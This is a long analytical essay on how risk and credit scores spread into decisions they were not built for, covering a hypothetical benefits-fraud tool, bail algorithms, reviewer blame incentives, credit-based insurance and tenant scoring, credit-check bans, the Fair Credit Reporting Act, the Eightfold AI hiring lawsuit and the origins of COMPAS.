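If officers investigate only flagged claims, they never record the 40 frauds that the tool missed. All 160 frauds they know of were flagged, so the tool seems to catch everything. To find the missed frauds, officers must also check a random sample of the 9,350 unflagged claims. Only about one in 234 of those is fraudulent, so a sample of 500 would probably turn up about two. A useful estimate of how many frauds the tool misses would take thousands of checks, and because most would find nothing, they would be easy to cut from a budget.

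Stopping payments can corrupt the records further. Suppose a fifth of the 490 honest claimants, 98 people, never challenge the decision because they missed the letter or found a job, and the office records their claims as fraudulent. The records would then show 258 correct flags out of 650, or 40%, although the true figure is still 25%. Robodebt had a similar flaw, since a person's failure to reply could turn a discrepancy into a debt. If the office retrains its model on these records, the next version may give similar people higher scores.

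Some decisions prevent the outcome that would have shown whether they were right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan, and a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. It gets worse as people rely more on a score to make decisions. Recording a score without acting on it leaves every outcome observable, but using it to reject people removes the evidence of whether it was right about them.

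### How people adapt

Once a score is used to stop payments, some claimants will try to change it, which they had little reason to do when it affected nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 in the context of monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down when authorities start using them for control.

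In the benefits office, people who commit fraud may learn that the tool relies on payroll records and switch to cash work. If half of the 160 whom the tool used to flag do this, it will flag only 80 fraudulent claims. It will still flag 490 honest ones, because the honest claimants didn't know they had anything to avoid. Only 14% of its flags will then be right.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues modelled this kind of behaviour in 2016 as a game they called strategic classification. An organisation announces a rule, and people then change the features the rule uses if the better outcome is worth more to them than the money or effort required. An organisation that expects this can set a stricter threshold, but Smitha Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that this burdens people who deserved a good outcome anyway, because they must now spend money or effort to prove it.

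Adaptation can also be welcome. If claimants respond to the tool by reporting new jobs sooner, their payments become more accurate. But Salaudeen and colleagues warn that developers who train an AI model to improve on a benchmark that measures the wrong thing may only be "teaching to the test".

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a more general account in 2020. They used the term performative prediction for cases in which using a model changes the data it will later face. Machine learning ordinarily treats the population as fixed. In their framework each model, written θ, produces its own population, D(θ), and the quantity to minimise is

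PR(θ) = the average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

An office might retrain the model whenever behaviour shifts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population doesn't react too strongly to each new version. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the population moves when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If people react more strongly than that, retraining may never settle.

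A stable model is the best one for the population it has produced. Another model might have produced a population with fewer errors, and routine checks on current data wouldn't reveal this. For instance, the office could end up with a tool that is very good at detecting the few frauds that still leave a payroll record.

### When deciding by score may be better

A score can turn out to be valid for its new use. Credit-based insurance scores passed one test of this when the US Federal Trade Commission found that they predicted car insurance claims. If the score doesn't decide, a person has to, and people also make mistakes. If officers working without the tool would wrongly stop 8% of honest claims, 784 people would lose their payments, compared with 490 with the tool. Keeping the decision with officers would then hurt more honest claimants, assuming that the officers caught no more fraud and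 corrected their mistakes no faster.

The main evidence for this argument comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided who could go home before trial, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from each defendant's age, current charges and criminal record.

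The researchers estimated that if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, failures to appear could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released didn't come back to court. The researchers also found that the algorithm could achieve gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

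Selective labels made the comparison difficult, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The team first estimated their behaviour from similar defendants whom judges had released. This would be misleading if judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records left out, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. So the team also compared judges, since some are more lenient than others and the court assigned cases to them more or less at random. The researchers knew how the defendants released by the most lenient judges had behaved, so they let the algorithm pick more of those defendants to jail until it matched the rate of stricter judges. The algorithm still did better than the stricter judges had.

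This is strong evidence that the judges ranked risk badly, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a court adopted the algorithm, because the study was a simulation on past cases. No judge saw a score, and no defendant or prosecutor could adapt to one. The judges may also have been weighing factors other than the risk of failing to appear, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or leave children without care. The researchers still found gains under several other definitions of risk, but they couldn't test every goal a judge might have.

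Other outcomes may be much harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used 160 models and years of detailed survey data to predict how the lives of US teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model for material hardship scored 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions of individual life outcomes from the usual data will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. Caseworkers might do no better, but an office would have to test that before it used the bail results to justify its own tool.

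Bail is also unusual because the law requires a prediction. A benefits officer usually has to establish a fact about the past, such as what someone earned in a given fortnight. A tool might be better than the officer at guessing which claims are wrong and still provide no evidence of what the claimant actually earned. Robodebt's averaged debts were legally defective because they lacked that evidence.

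## Why institutions and vendors let the role expand

An office could avoid many of these errors by testing a score in its new role before relying on it. But the managers, reviewers and vendors who would have to ask for that test often benefit when the score gets more power, while its mistakes mostly hurt other people.

### Saving on review

The benefits office would need 47 reviewers to examine its 650 daily flags properly, and it has four. If a reviewer costs $60,000 a year, the office saves about $2.6 million a year by applying the default to the remaining cases instead of hiring 43 more people. The saving shows up in the next budget, but the office bears the cost of wrongly stopped payments only if enough claimants appeal or sue. The Australian government included Robodebt's promised savings in its budget years before it paid compensation.

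In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) lists lower costs, greater accuracy and greater consistency among governments' reasons for adopting algorithms. An office can save money without dismissing anyone by giving each reviewer more cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when volumes rise. Some contracts strengthen the incentive to cut costs. WISeR, a US Medicare programme, pays technology companies a share of the spending they avert.

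### Protection from blame

Reviewers have incentives of their own, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose an officer has read a flagged claim and thinks there is a chance q that the flag is wrong. If she overrides it correctly she gets credit B, and if she overrides it wrongly she takes blame L. Overriding also costs her effort c. Confirming the flag brings her neither credit nor blame. Overriding then pays only if

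qB − (1 − q)L − c > 0

which rearranges to

q > (c + L) / (B + L)

With the invented values B = 1, L = 10 and c = 0.5, the right-hand side is 10.5/11, so she must be about 95% sure that the flag is wrong before she overrides it. But the office should want her to override whenever q is above one third, under the costs assumed earlier for stopping a payment (40 for a false positive and 20 for a missed fraud).

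Simpler paperwork would barely help, because she would need to be 91% sure the flag was wrong even if overriding took no effort. Cutting the blame for a mistaken override from 10 to 1 would lower the figure to 75%. Leaving that blame at 10 and adding equal blame for confirming a wrong flag would lower it to 50%. Without that added blame, she would have no incentive to override if the effort exceeded the credit, however sure she was. The model leaves out her concern for the claimant, which could outweigh these incentives in a real office.

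*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses decisions in which a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the algorithm's recommendation. The paper shows that she then follows recommendations too often and makes too little use of what she knows about the case that the algorithm doesn't. One remedy it proposes is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain.

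Some of the best field evidence comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. Judges there could already see each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, a new policy began recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions for these groups rose by 50%. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off. Albright argues that this is probably because judges who follow a recommendation share the blame for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. This is an inference, since the data don't include judges' motives. But better predictions can't easily explain the change, because the method of calculating risk stayed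 the same.

Doctors may face a similar pressure. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% sided with the patient. The figure was 50% if an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% if the system had found it. In a follow-up with 282 people, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who wrongly cleared a scan after reading it just once, when the AI had already flagged it. The figure was 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. The workflow an institution chooses can therefore change how much doctors are blamed for wrongly overriding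 an AI.

People who override an AI don't always face this penalty. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked laypeople in the US and Germany, and German doctors, to judge a doctor whose patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they thought accepting and rejecting it were about equally reasonable. Some of the blame may therefore be for departing from normal practice. Radiologists in Britain's National Health Service, interviewed for *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, were at first slightly wary of disagreeing with a chest X-ray tool but soon became comfortable overriding it. They could see the patient's history and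 earlier images, which the software didn't use, whereas a benefits officer with three minutes and a summary screen has much less to go on.

### Moral crumple zones

The person nearest to a failure can also take the blame for decisions made far above her. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation at her expense.

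One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and managers had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks, but early headlines attributed the accident to human error.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system drove. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment.

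Elish sets limits on the idea. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to find the software fault before the public heard of it. She also writes about how American culture assigns blame, not how courts assign liability. An operator in a crumple zone may still have done something wrong. For example, investigators considered whether the Uber driver had been looking at her phone.

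*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the idea on about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with no sign of which member had caused it. They gave a human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. They apparently saw the AI as having less freedom to act. But other experiments have found that people readily blame the AI, so the result may depend on presenting the two as a team.

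Elish argues that reviewers absorb blame, while Albright argues that they escape it by following the recommendation. Both can be right if confirming a flag is safe on an ordinary day and dangerous only after a public scandal. An officer deciding her fortieth case of the day will mostly think about the ordinary risk. Her managers have less reason to check whether her review works, because they can blame her if a scandal comes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) concludes that whoever answers for a decision needs real discretion over it as well as something to lose.

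### A number to cite

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust their judgment. A score of 84 is easier to quote in a refusal letter and compare between offices than an officer's impression that a claimant's story was implausible.

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large US criminal courts, where bail hearings typically lasted about five minutes. Under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, the judges followed risk scores inconsistently and cited them selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge can cite a high score even if they would have jailed the defendant anyway. People who later read the written record may still conclude that scores drive decisions, which can make it easier for an administrator to propose relying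 on them formally.

Audits can also reward organisations for documenting human review, even when the review is careless. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organisation's control procedures instead of the work itself, and that organisations then arrange their work to produce evidence for auditors. Power was writing about audits generally, but the pattern fits review of automated flags. It is much easier to prove that an officer confirmed every refusal, which a log can show, than to prove that she thought about any of them.

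### Vendors' markets and contracts

A company that sells a tool for flagging claims can sell more of it if customers also use it to rank and refuse claims. There is little direct evidence that vendors push for this. Kornweitz quotes a warning that face recognition has "a host of potential lucrative markets", from targeted advertising to tracking employees, but this describes an opportunity rather than what any company did.

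There is better evidence of how vendors limit their responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports that only 17% of the AI contracts in one study included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for ordinary online software. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that AI contracts have largely capped the vendor's liability and left customers responsible for how they use the tool. That was reasonable when a person made all the consequential decisions. Some large buyers now demand performance warranties and audit rights, but vendors resist some of these demands.

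Standard terms for generative AI are similar. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that OpenAI lets users own what its models produce but requires them to evaluate it for accuracy. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) objects that consumers end up responsible for results that depend heavily on a model only the company controls. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) connects such disclaimers to Elish's argument: if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the blame goes to the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

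Vendors can fairly disclaim responsibility for where a customer sets the threshold or how much time its officers get for each case, because they don't control those choices. But that is a poor reason to refuse to promise that the tool works as documented. A vendor that is paid for each additional use and bears little of the cost of mistakes has no financial reason to discourage uses it never tested.

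### The advantages of calling a tool advisory

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Green points out that, read literally, any nominal human involvement avoids the restriction, so an agency can lighten its duties by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Green identifies this incentive but doesn't count how many agencies have acted on it. In guidance against token review, European and British regulators warn that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. The EU's AI Act has its own exemption for some tools that only support a human's assessment.

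He also surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't provide this oversight, since they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. The policies also make faulty tools look safe enough to adopt, while shifting responsibility from the leaders who chose the tools to the staff who operate them. Governments and vendors can then "have it both ways". Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received, but answered critics by calling it a mere second opinion.

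One reply is that badly designed oversight proves little about well-designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. An officer with three minutes per case lacks the information, and one who fears blame for every override may lack the right intentions, but an office could fix both problems. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how good oversight could become.

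He can still argue convincingly that even perfect reviewers wouldn't make a tool acceptable to people who object to its purpose, such as critics who oppose any police use of face recognition. He would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify the tool and show evidence that people can oversee it before they adopt it. Agencies should bear that burden of proof because human review is easy to promise.

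### How small steps add up

A tool can take over decisions without anyone intending it. At the benefits office, one manager may sort the queue, another hold payments and a third leave vacancies unfilled, all for sensible reasons. These steps become hard to reverse once the savings are built into the budget and the officers who knew how to investigate a claim have left, even though each step looks reversible because one instruction could lift the hold. So many people have contributed that it is hard to hold any of them responsible, which Elish describes using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's term, the "problem of many hands".

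Purchasing rules may not catch a change in an AI system's role. Johnson and Dotan (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven US cities. They found that practices shaped by decades-old laws determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it afterwards. Even a careful review at purchase would cover only the use the city had in mind then. Lowering a threshold two years later isn't a purchase, so it may not prompt any review.

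This innocent explanation still needs checking in each case, as the concealment behind Robodebt shows.

### Telling learning from drift

Expansion can also be a sensible response to experience. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. A court that found the same among its own judges would have good reason to give the algorithm more weight, at least if predicting misconduct is the whole task. Claimants may also be better off with a consistent rule than with a decision that depends on which officer handles the case.

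If an office is learning from evidence, the evidence should come before the expansion and should concern the new role, including the harm done by false positives. The office should also give the score less power when the results are bad. If the office is drifting, it will give the score more power when backlogs grow or staff leave, whatever the evidence about the score's accuracy. Esthappan cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell just as sharply as official support waned. That pattern suggests judges were responding more to their institution than to the tool's track record.

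An office can also test whether fear of blame makes its reviewers agree with the tool. Suppose it promises a randomly chosen half of them that they won't be penalised for honest overrides, and their override rate rises to 30% while the other half's stays at 10%. The tool is equally accurate for both groups, so fear of blame must explain much of the earlier agreement. If an investigation finds that most of the extra overrides were correct, the penalties had been hiding the tool's mistakes.

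## Credit scores beyond lending

Credit scoring has spread into new roles over decades, so there is evidence about how several of those expansions turned out. US lenders, insurers, landlords and employers all use people's borrowing records, but they don't all use the same score, and employers usually don't see a score.

### How an estimate became a cutoff

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. The best-known US version is the general-purpose score that FICO, then called Fair Isaac, introduced in 1989. It runs from 300 to 850 and predicts whether someone will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. It doesn't measure income or savings. A score of 700 also doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, because the share of people with that score who miss payments changes with the economy.

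Mortgage lenders mostly judged credit files by hand until 1995, when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began encouraging them to use FICO scores. These two government-sponsored companies buy mortgages from US lenders, so lenders had good reason to follow their guidance. Freddie Mac meant the score to determine how closely an underwriter examined a file. Underwriters could do a basic review of applicants who scored above 660, but they were to examine files between 620 and 660 thoroughly and treat those below 620 with particular caution.

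Many lenders came to treat a credit score of 620 as a dividing line. In 2010 Benjamin Keys and colleagues compared subprime loans on either side of it, using the threshold method described earlier. Among loans with little proof of income, lenders sold investors about twice as many just above the line as just below it. The loans above the line defaulted roughly 10% to 25% more often, even though the borrowers had slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they knew they could sell the loan. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman argued instead that lenders had adopted 620 as a screening rule because of the 1995 guidance, and checked less above it whether or not they meant to sell. Under either explanation, a score just over the line replaced some of the checking that people would otherwise have done.

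Fannie Mae later made a credit score of 620 a formal minimum for most loans, then dropped it in November 2025 for loans that its own underwriting software assesses. Fannie Mae announced both changes, whereas the earlier shift from advice about scrutiny to a rule of thumb about whom to trust is much closer to function creep.

### Car insurance

Since the mid-1990s, insurers have used credit-based insurance scores, and generally not lending scores, to price policies. Both kinds of score draw on the same kinds of records, including late payments, bankruptcies, the length of a person's credit history and how close she is to her credit limits. But developers build insurance scores to predict the number or cost of the claims a customer will file. Insurers therefore avoided one of the mistakes described earlier, because they didn't simply assume that a score built to predict missed loan payments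 would also predict car accidents.

Congress ordered a study of these scores in 2003, after insurers had used them for several years. *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, examined a database of car insurance policies. The FTC modelled the cost of claims with and without the scores, then added controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. It found that the scores predicted both how many claims people filed and what those claims cost.

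Adding the scores to the model also raised the average predicted cost of claims by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers. These are changes in predicted risk, which insurers use to set premiums, not changes in the premiums themselves.

The scores did more than stand in for race and ethnicity. They predicted claims within each minority group, which they couldn't have done if they measured only group membership. They also raised predicted costs by 8.9% for African Americans and 3.5% for Hispanics in a model that already controlled for race and ethnicity, where a pure proxy would have added nothing. The FTC attributed only the difference from the estimates without those controls, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, to the scores acting as a proxy.

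The FTC then tried to build a score with smaller gaps between groups. It controlled for race, ethnicity and income while building one model, built another from white customers' data alone, and in a third gave less weight to the variables that differed most between groups. None narrowed the gaps while still predicting risk effectively. The FTC said such a model might exist but none was readily available.

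Consumer groups criticised the study, comparing its data collection to a government study of smoking that relied on data picked by the tobacco industry, the Honolulu Advertiser reported. The FTC did check a second set of claims data, which partly answers this criticism. The objection that nobody could explain the correlation was harder to dismiss, and the FTC agreed that it lacked the evidence to choose between the proposed explanations. Critics quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007) argued that if insurers didn't have to explain a connection, they could price policies by hair colour.

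The hair colour argument shows that some people want more than accurate prediction from a price, but it doesn't show that the scores predict badly. Norma Garcia of Consumers Union, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Consumer group says FTC report proves credit scoring costs minorities* (2007), thought it unfair to charge people with spotless driving records more because of how they pay their bills. A driver can lower her accident risk by driving carefully, but that won't improve her credit record. The scores may also partly reflect who files a claim after a minor accident, since someone with savings can more easily pay for a dented door herself. An insurer needs to predict those claims too, but filing one is a poor reason to call someone a worse driver. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers set prices by credit history, even though it helps predict claims.

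### Renting a home

Landlords, utilities and mobile phone companies also typically check someone's credit history before agreeing to a long contract, according to Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016). Some landlords require a minimum credit score. Others buy a tenant score, which may combine credit data with eviction or criminal records. Such records can be wrong, as Lageson found in New Jersey.

Much less independent evidence exists about tenant scores than about insurance scores, and a tenant's circumstances can make old debts a poor predictor of whether they will pay future rent. Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher, applied for a flat in 2021. The screening company SafeRent gave her a score of 324, but the landlord's minimum was 443. She had references showing that she had paid her rent for years, and the voucher would have covered much of the new rent. A class action in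 her name alleged that SafeRent's score ignored the voucher and that this discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It also agreed to stop giving landlords scores for voucher holders unless an outside body validated the scores. Test designers would have asked for similar validation before anyone used the score.

### Hiring

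Employers who run credit checks generally receive a version of the applicant's credit report, which lists debts and missed payments but not a lending score. Each employer has to decide how to interpret the report. The effect of a credit check is therefore harder to study than the effect of a score threshold such as 620, because employers share no common cutoff for comparing people on either side.

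The case for credit checks is also weaker in hiring than in insurance. Clifford and Shoag's *No More Credit Score* mentions earlier work suggesting that people with low credit scores perform no worse at their jobs. According to the paper, Washington State restricted the checks in 2007, and ten states and three municipalities had such laws by 2016. Supporters hoped the laws would help minority applicants and others whose poor credit kept them out of work.

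The bans seem to have helped some of these people. Clifford and Shoag combined credit data for small areas with records of where employed people lived, and found that employment rose among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience in job advertisements. They had apparently replaced credit checks with these requirements, and Clifford and Shoag warned that this might leave minority applicants relatively worse off.

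Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found stronger evidence of harm. They estimated that the bans reduced the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. Among Black people who found work, the rate of involuntary departures from new jobs rose by 4 percentage points, which suggests that employers became worse at matching people to jobs.

This is surprising, because Black Americans have poorer credit records on average. The working-paper version of *Deleting a Signal* attributes it to interviews and other screening tools being less reliable for Black applicants. Suppose an interviewer often misjudges reliable Black applicants but rarely misjudges reliable white ones. A clean credit report then helps a Black applicant more, because it corrects a mistake the interviewer is less likely to make about a white applicant. A ban removes that correction and leaves the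 employer relying on the interview. Whether a group gains from a ban therefore depends on both its average credit record and how informative credit reports are about its members compared with other screening tools.

Bans may also affect how many jobs employers advertise. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* compared occupations that the laws covered with exempt ones, typically jobs in which workers could easily embezzle money or steal from customers. It estimated that vacancies in the covered occupations fell by 5.5%. An early draft estimated a fall of about 12% in the average county, so the estimate depends on the method. The comparison also assumes that demand for the two kinds of job would have moved together without the bans. The researchers couldn't test this directly, but they found no divergence before the bans.

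These results are compatible, since a ban could help people in areas with poor credit, hurt Black applicants on average and discourage some hiring. The results don't establish that a credit report is a good measure of a worker. The rise in involuntary departures suggests that credit reports contain some useful information, contrary to the earlier work on job performance, but this could be because employers' other tools are so poor. A legislature that bans a questionable signal should probably consider what employers will use instead.

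### A law that follows information to its use

Federal law didn't stop employers from using credit reports, so states had to. But the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is unusual for a law of its age in that many of its duties depend on what someone uses information for, whatever its source.

The Act regulates consumer reporting agencies, organisations that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others. The information can concern someone's character or way of life as well as her debts. It becomes a consumer report if anyone uses it, expects to use it or collects it as "a factor in establishing the consumer's eligibility" for credit, insurance, employment or certain other things. Because the report need only be a factor, a company can't escape the Act by calling its product advisory. (In the EU, the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 treated a credit score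 as a decision in itself where lenders draw strongly on it.)

In 2013 the FTC brought a case against Filiquarian, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. The company said in its terms that its reports weren't meant for employment screening, but it suggested in advertisements using them to check job applicants. The FTC treated the company as a consumer reporting agency despite the disclaimer.

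Agencies may supply reports only for purposes listed in the Act. In hiring, the employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it wants a report and get her permission. The employer must also certify to the agency that it has done this, that it will follow the rules on rejections, and that it won't use the report to break equal opportunity laws. If it intends to reject her because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute any errors with the agency, which must investigate and correct them.

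In lending and insurance, the notice usually comes after the decision. The US Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that an insurer owes a new customer a notice only if using her credit report gave her a worse rate than she would have received if the insurer had ignored her credit. This comparison resembles the measure of score influence described earlier, but for a single customer. An insurer can make it exactly by running its pricing formula twice, with and without her credit information. Under this rule, a customer whose good record should have earned her a discount may never learn that an error deprived her of it, as long as she paid no more than the rate that ignores credit.

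The list of purposes does block some reuse. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order that stopped the credit bureau Trans Union from selling marketers lists drawn from its credit files, because ordinary marketing wasn't a listed purpose. But the listed purposes include credit, insurance, employment, some government licences and benefits, and any legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer starts, such as applying for a flat. A record that a bank supplied to help other lenders can therefore lawfully affect someone's car insurance, home and job, without anyone having to show that it is good evidence for each of these uses.

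Agencies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their information. That duty most clearly covers facts, such as whether someone missed a payment. Whether it also covers scores came up in a lawsuit against the credit bureau Equifax, which sent lenders wrong scores for three weeks in 2022 because of a coding error. Equifax argued that it could reasonably have read the duty as not covering scores. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge let the claim under the Act proceed and distinguished earlier cases in which companies had correctly reported a misleading score. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle. A miscalculated score is thus a different legal problem from a correctly calculated score that predicts the wrong thing.

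### The Eightfold lawsuit

A current lawsuit will test whether the Act covers AI scores of job applicants. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Large employers such as Microsoft and PayPal use Eightfold's hiring software. The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, concerns the company's Match Score, which rates how well an applicant fits a job from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

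According to the complaint, the software first compares the applicant's experience with the job description. It then calculates features such as overlapping skills, career progression and similarity to people who have done the job well. Finally, it combines these into a prediction, using the known outcomes of tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs. Those outcomes include who got an interview, an offer or a job, so the score may partly predict which people employers tend to choose rather than who would do the job well.

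The plaintiffs say that Eightfold adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone reads their applications. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. She says she received no separate notice of a report, no copy of one and no chance to correct it. The complaint doesn't establish what score she received or whether it caused her rejection.

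The plaintiffs have to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports without following the Act's procedures. They don't have to prove bias, unlike the plaintiffs in the discrimination suit against Workday. A judge allowed the California claims in that suit to proceed in June (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Wilful violations of the Act carry damages of $100 to $1,000 each, which the National Law Review notes could add up quickly for a database of a billion profiles.

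Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the question and that courts shouldn't stretch decades-old laws to do it.

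In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that enforces the Act, supported the plaintiffs' reading. It issued guidance that a company might be covered if it scores workers using data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2025, as Built In reports. The statute hasn't changed, so a court can still adopt the same reasoning.

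Under that distinction, Eightfold looks like a supplier of office software if it only processes an employer's own applications. It looks more like a background-check company if it adds outside information about applicants or carries what it learned about them from one employer to another. The company and the plaintiffs disagree about which of these it does, and this is the main question they need to resolve. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true.

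The case has moved to a federal court in northern California. It was at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still treated the question as undecided on 1 October.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain the right to see their reports and correct errors, such as a wrong job title or a profile that belongs to someone else. A win would do less for an applicant whose details are correct but whose score of 2 is a bad prediction, because the Act doesn't require a company to show that its score predicts job performance. An employer that built the same score itself, from its own applications, would probably not have to give applicants any of these rights, because no outside agency would have supplied a report.

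## Risk scores in courts and policing

American judges see risk scores mainly soon after an arrest, when they decide whether someone can go home before trial, and after a conviction, when they choose a sentence. Function creep in sentencing is unusually well documented because the developer of COMPAS, a widely used score, testified in court about what he had built it for.

### How COMPAS reached sentencing

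Tim Brennan and Dave Wells founded Northpointe in 1989 and built COMPAS for corrections staff, who manage people in prison or on probation. The software uses criminal records and an interview to give a person separate scores, from 1 to 10, for their risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending. A separate part identifies needs such as housing, work or help with drug use. In a user guide, Northpointe (2011) listed placement, supervision and case management as the decisions that COMPAS informed. For example, a probation officer could use it to decide how often someone should report and whether they needed treatment.

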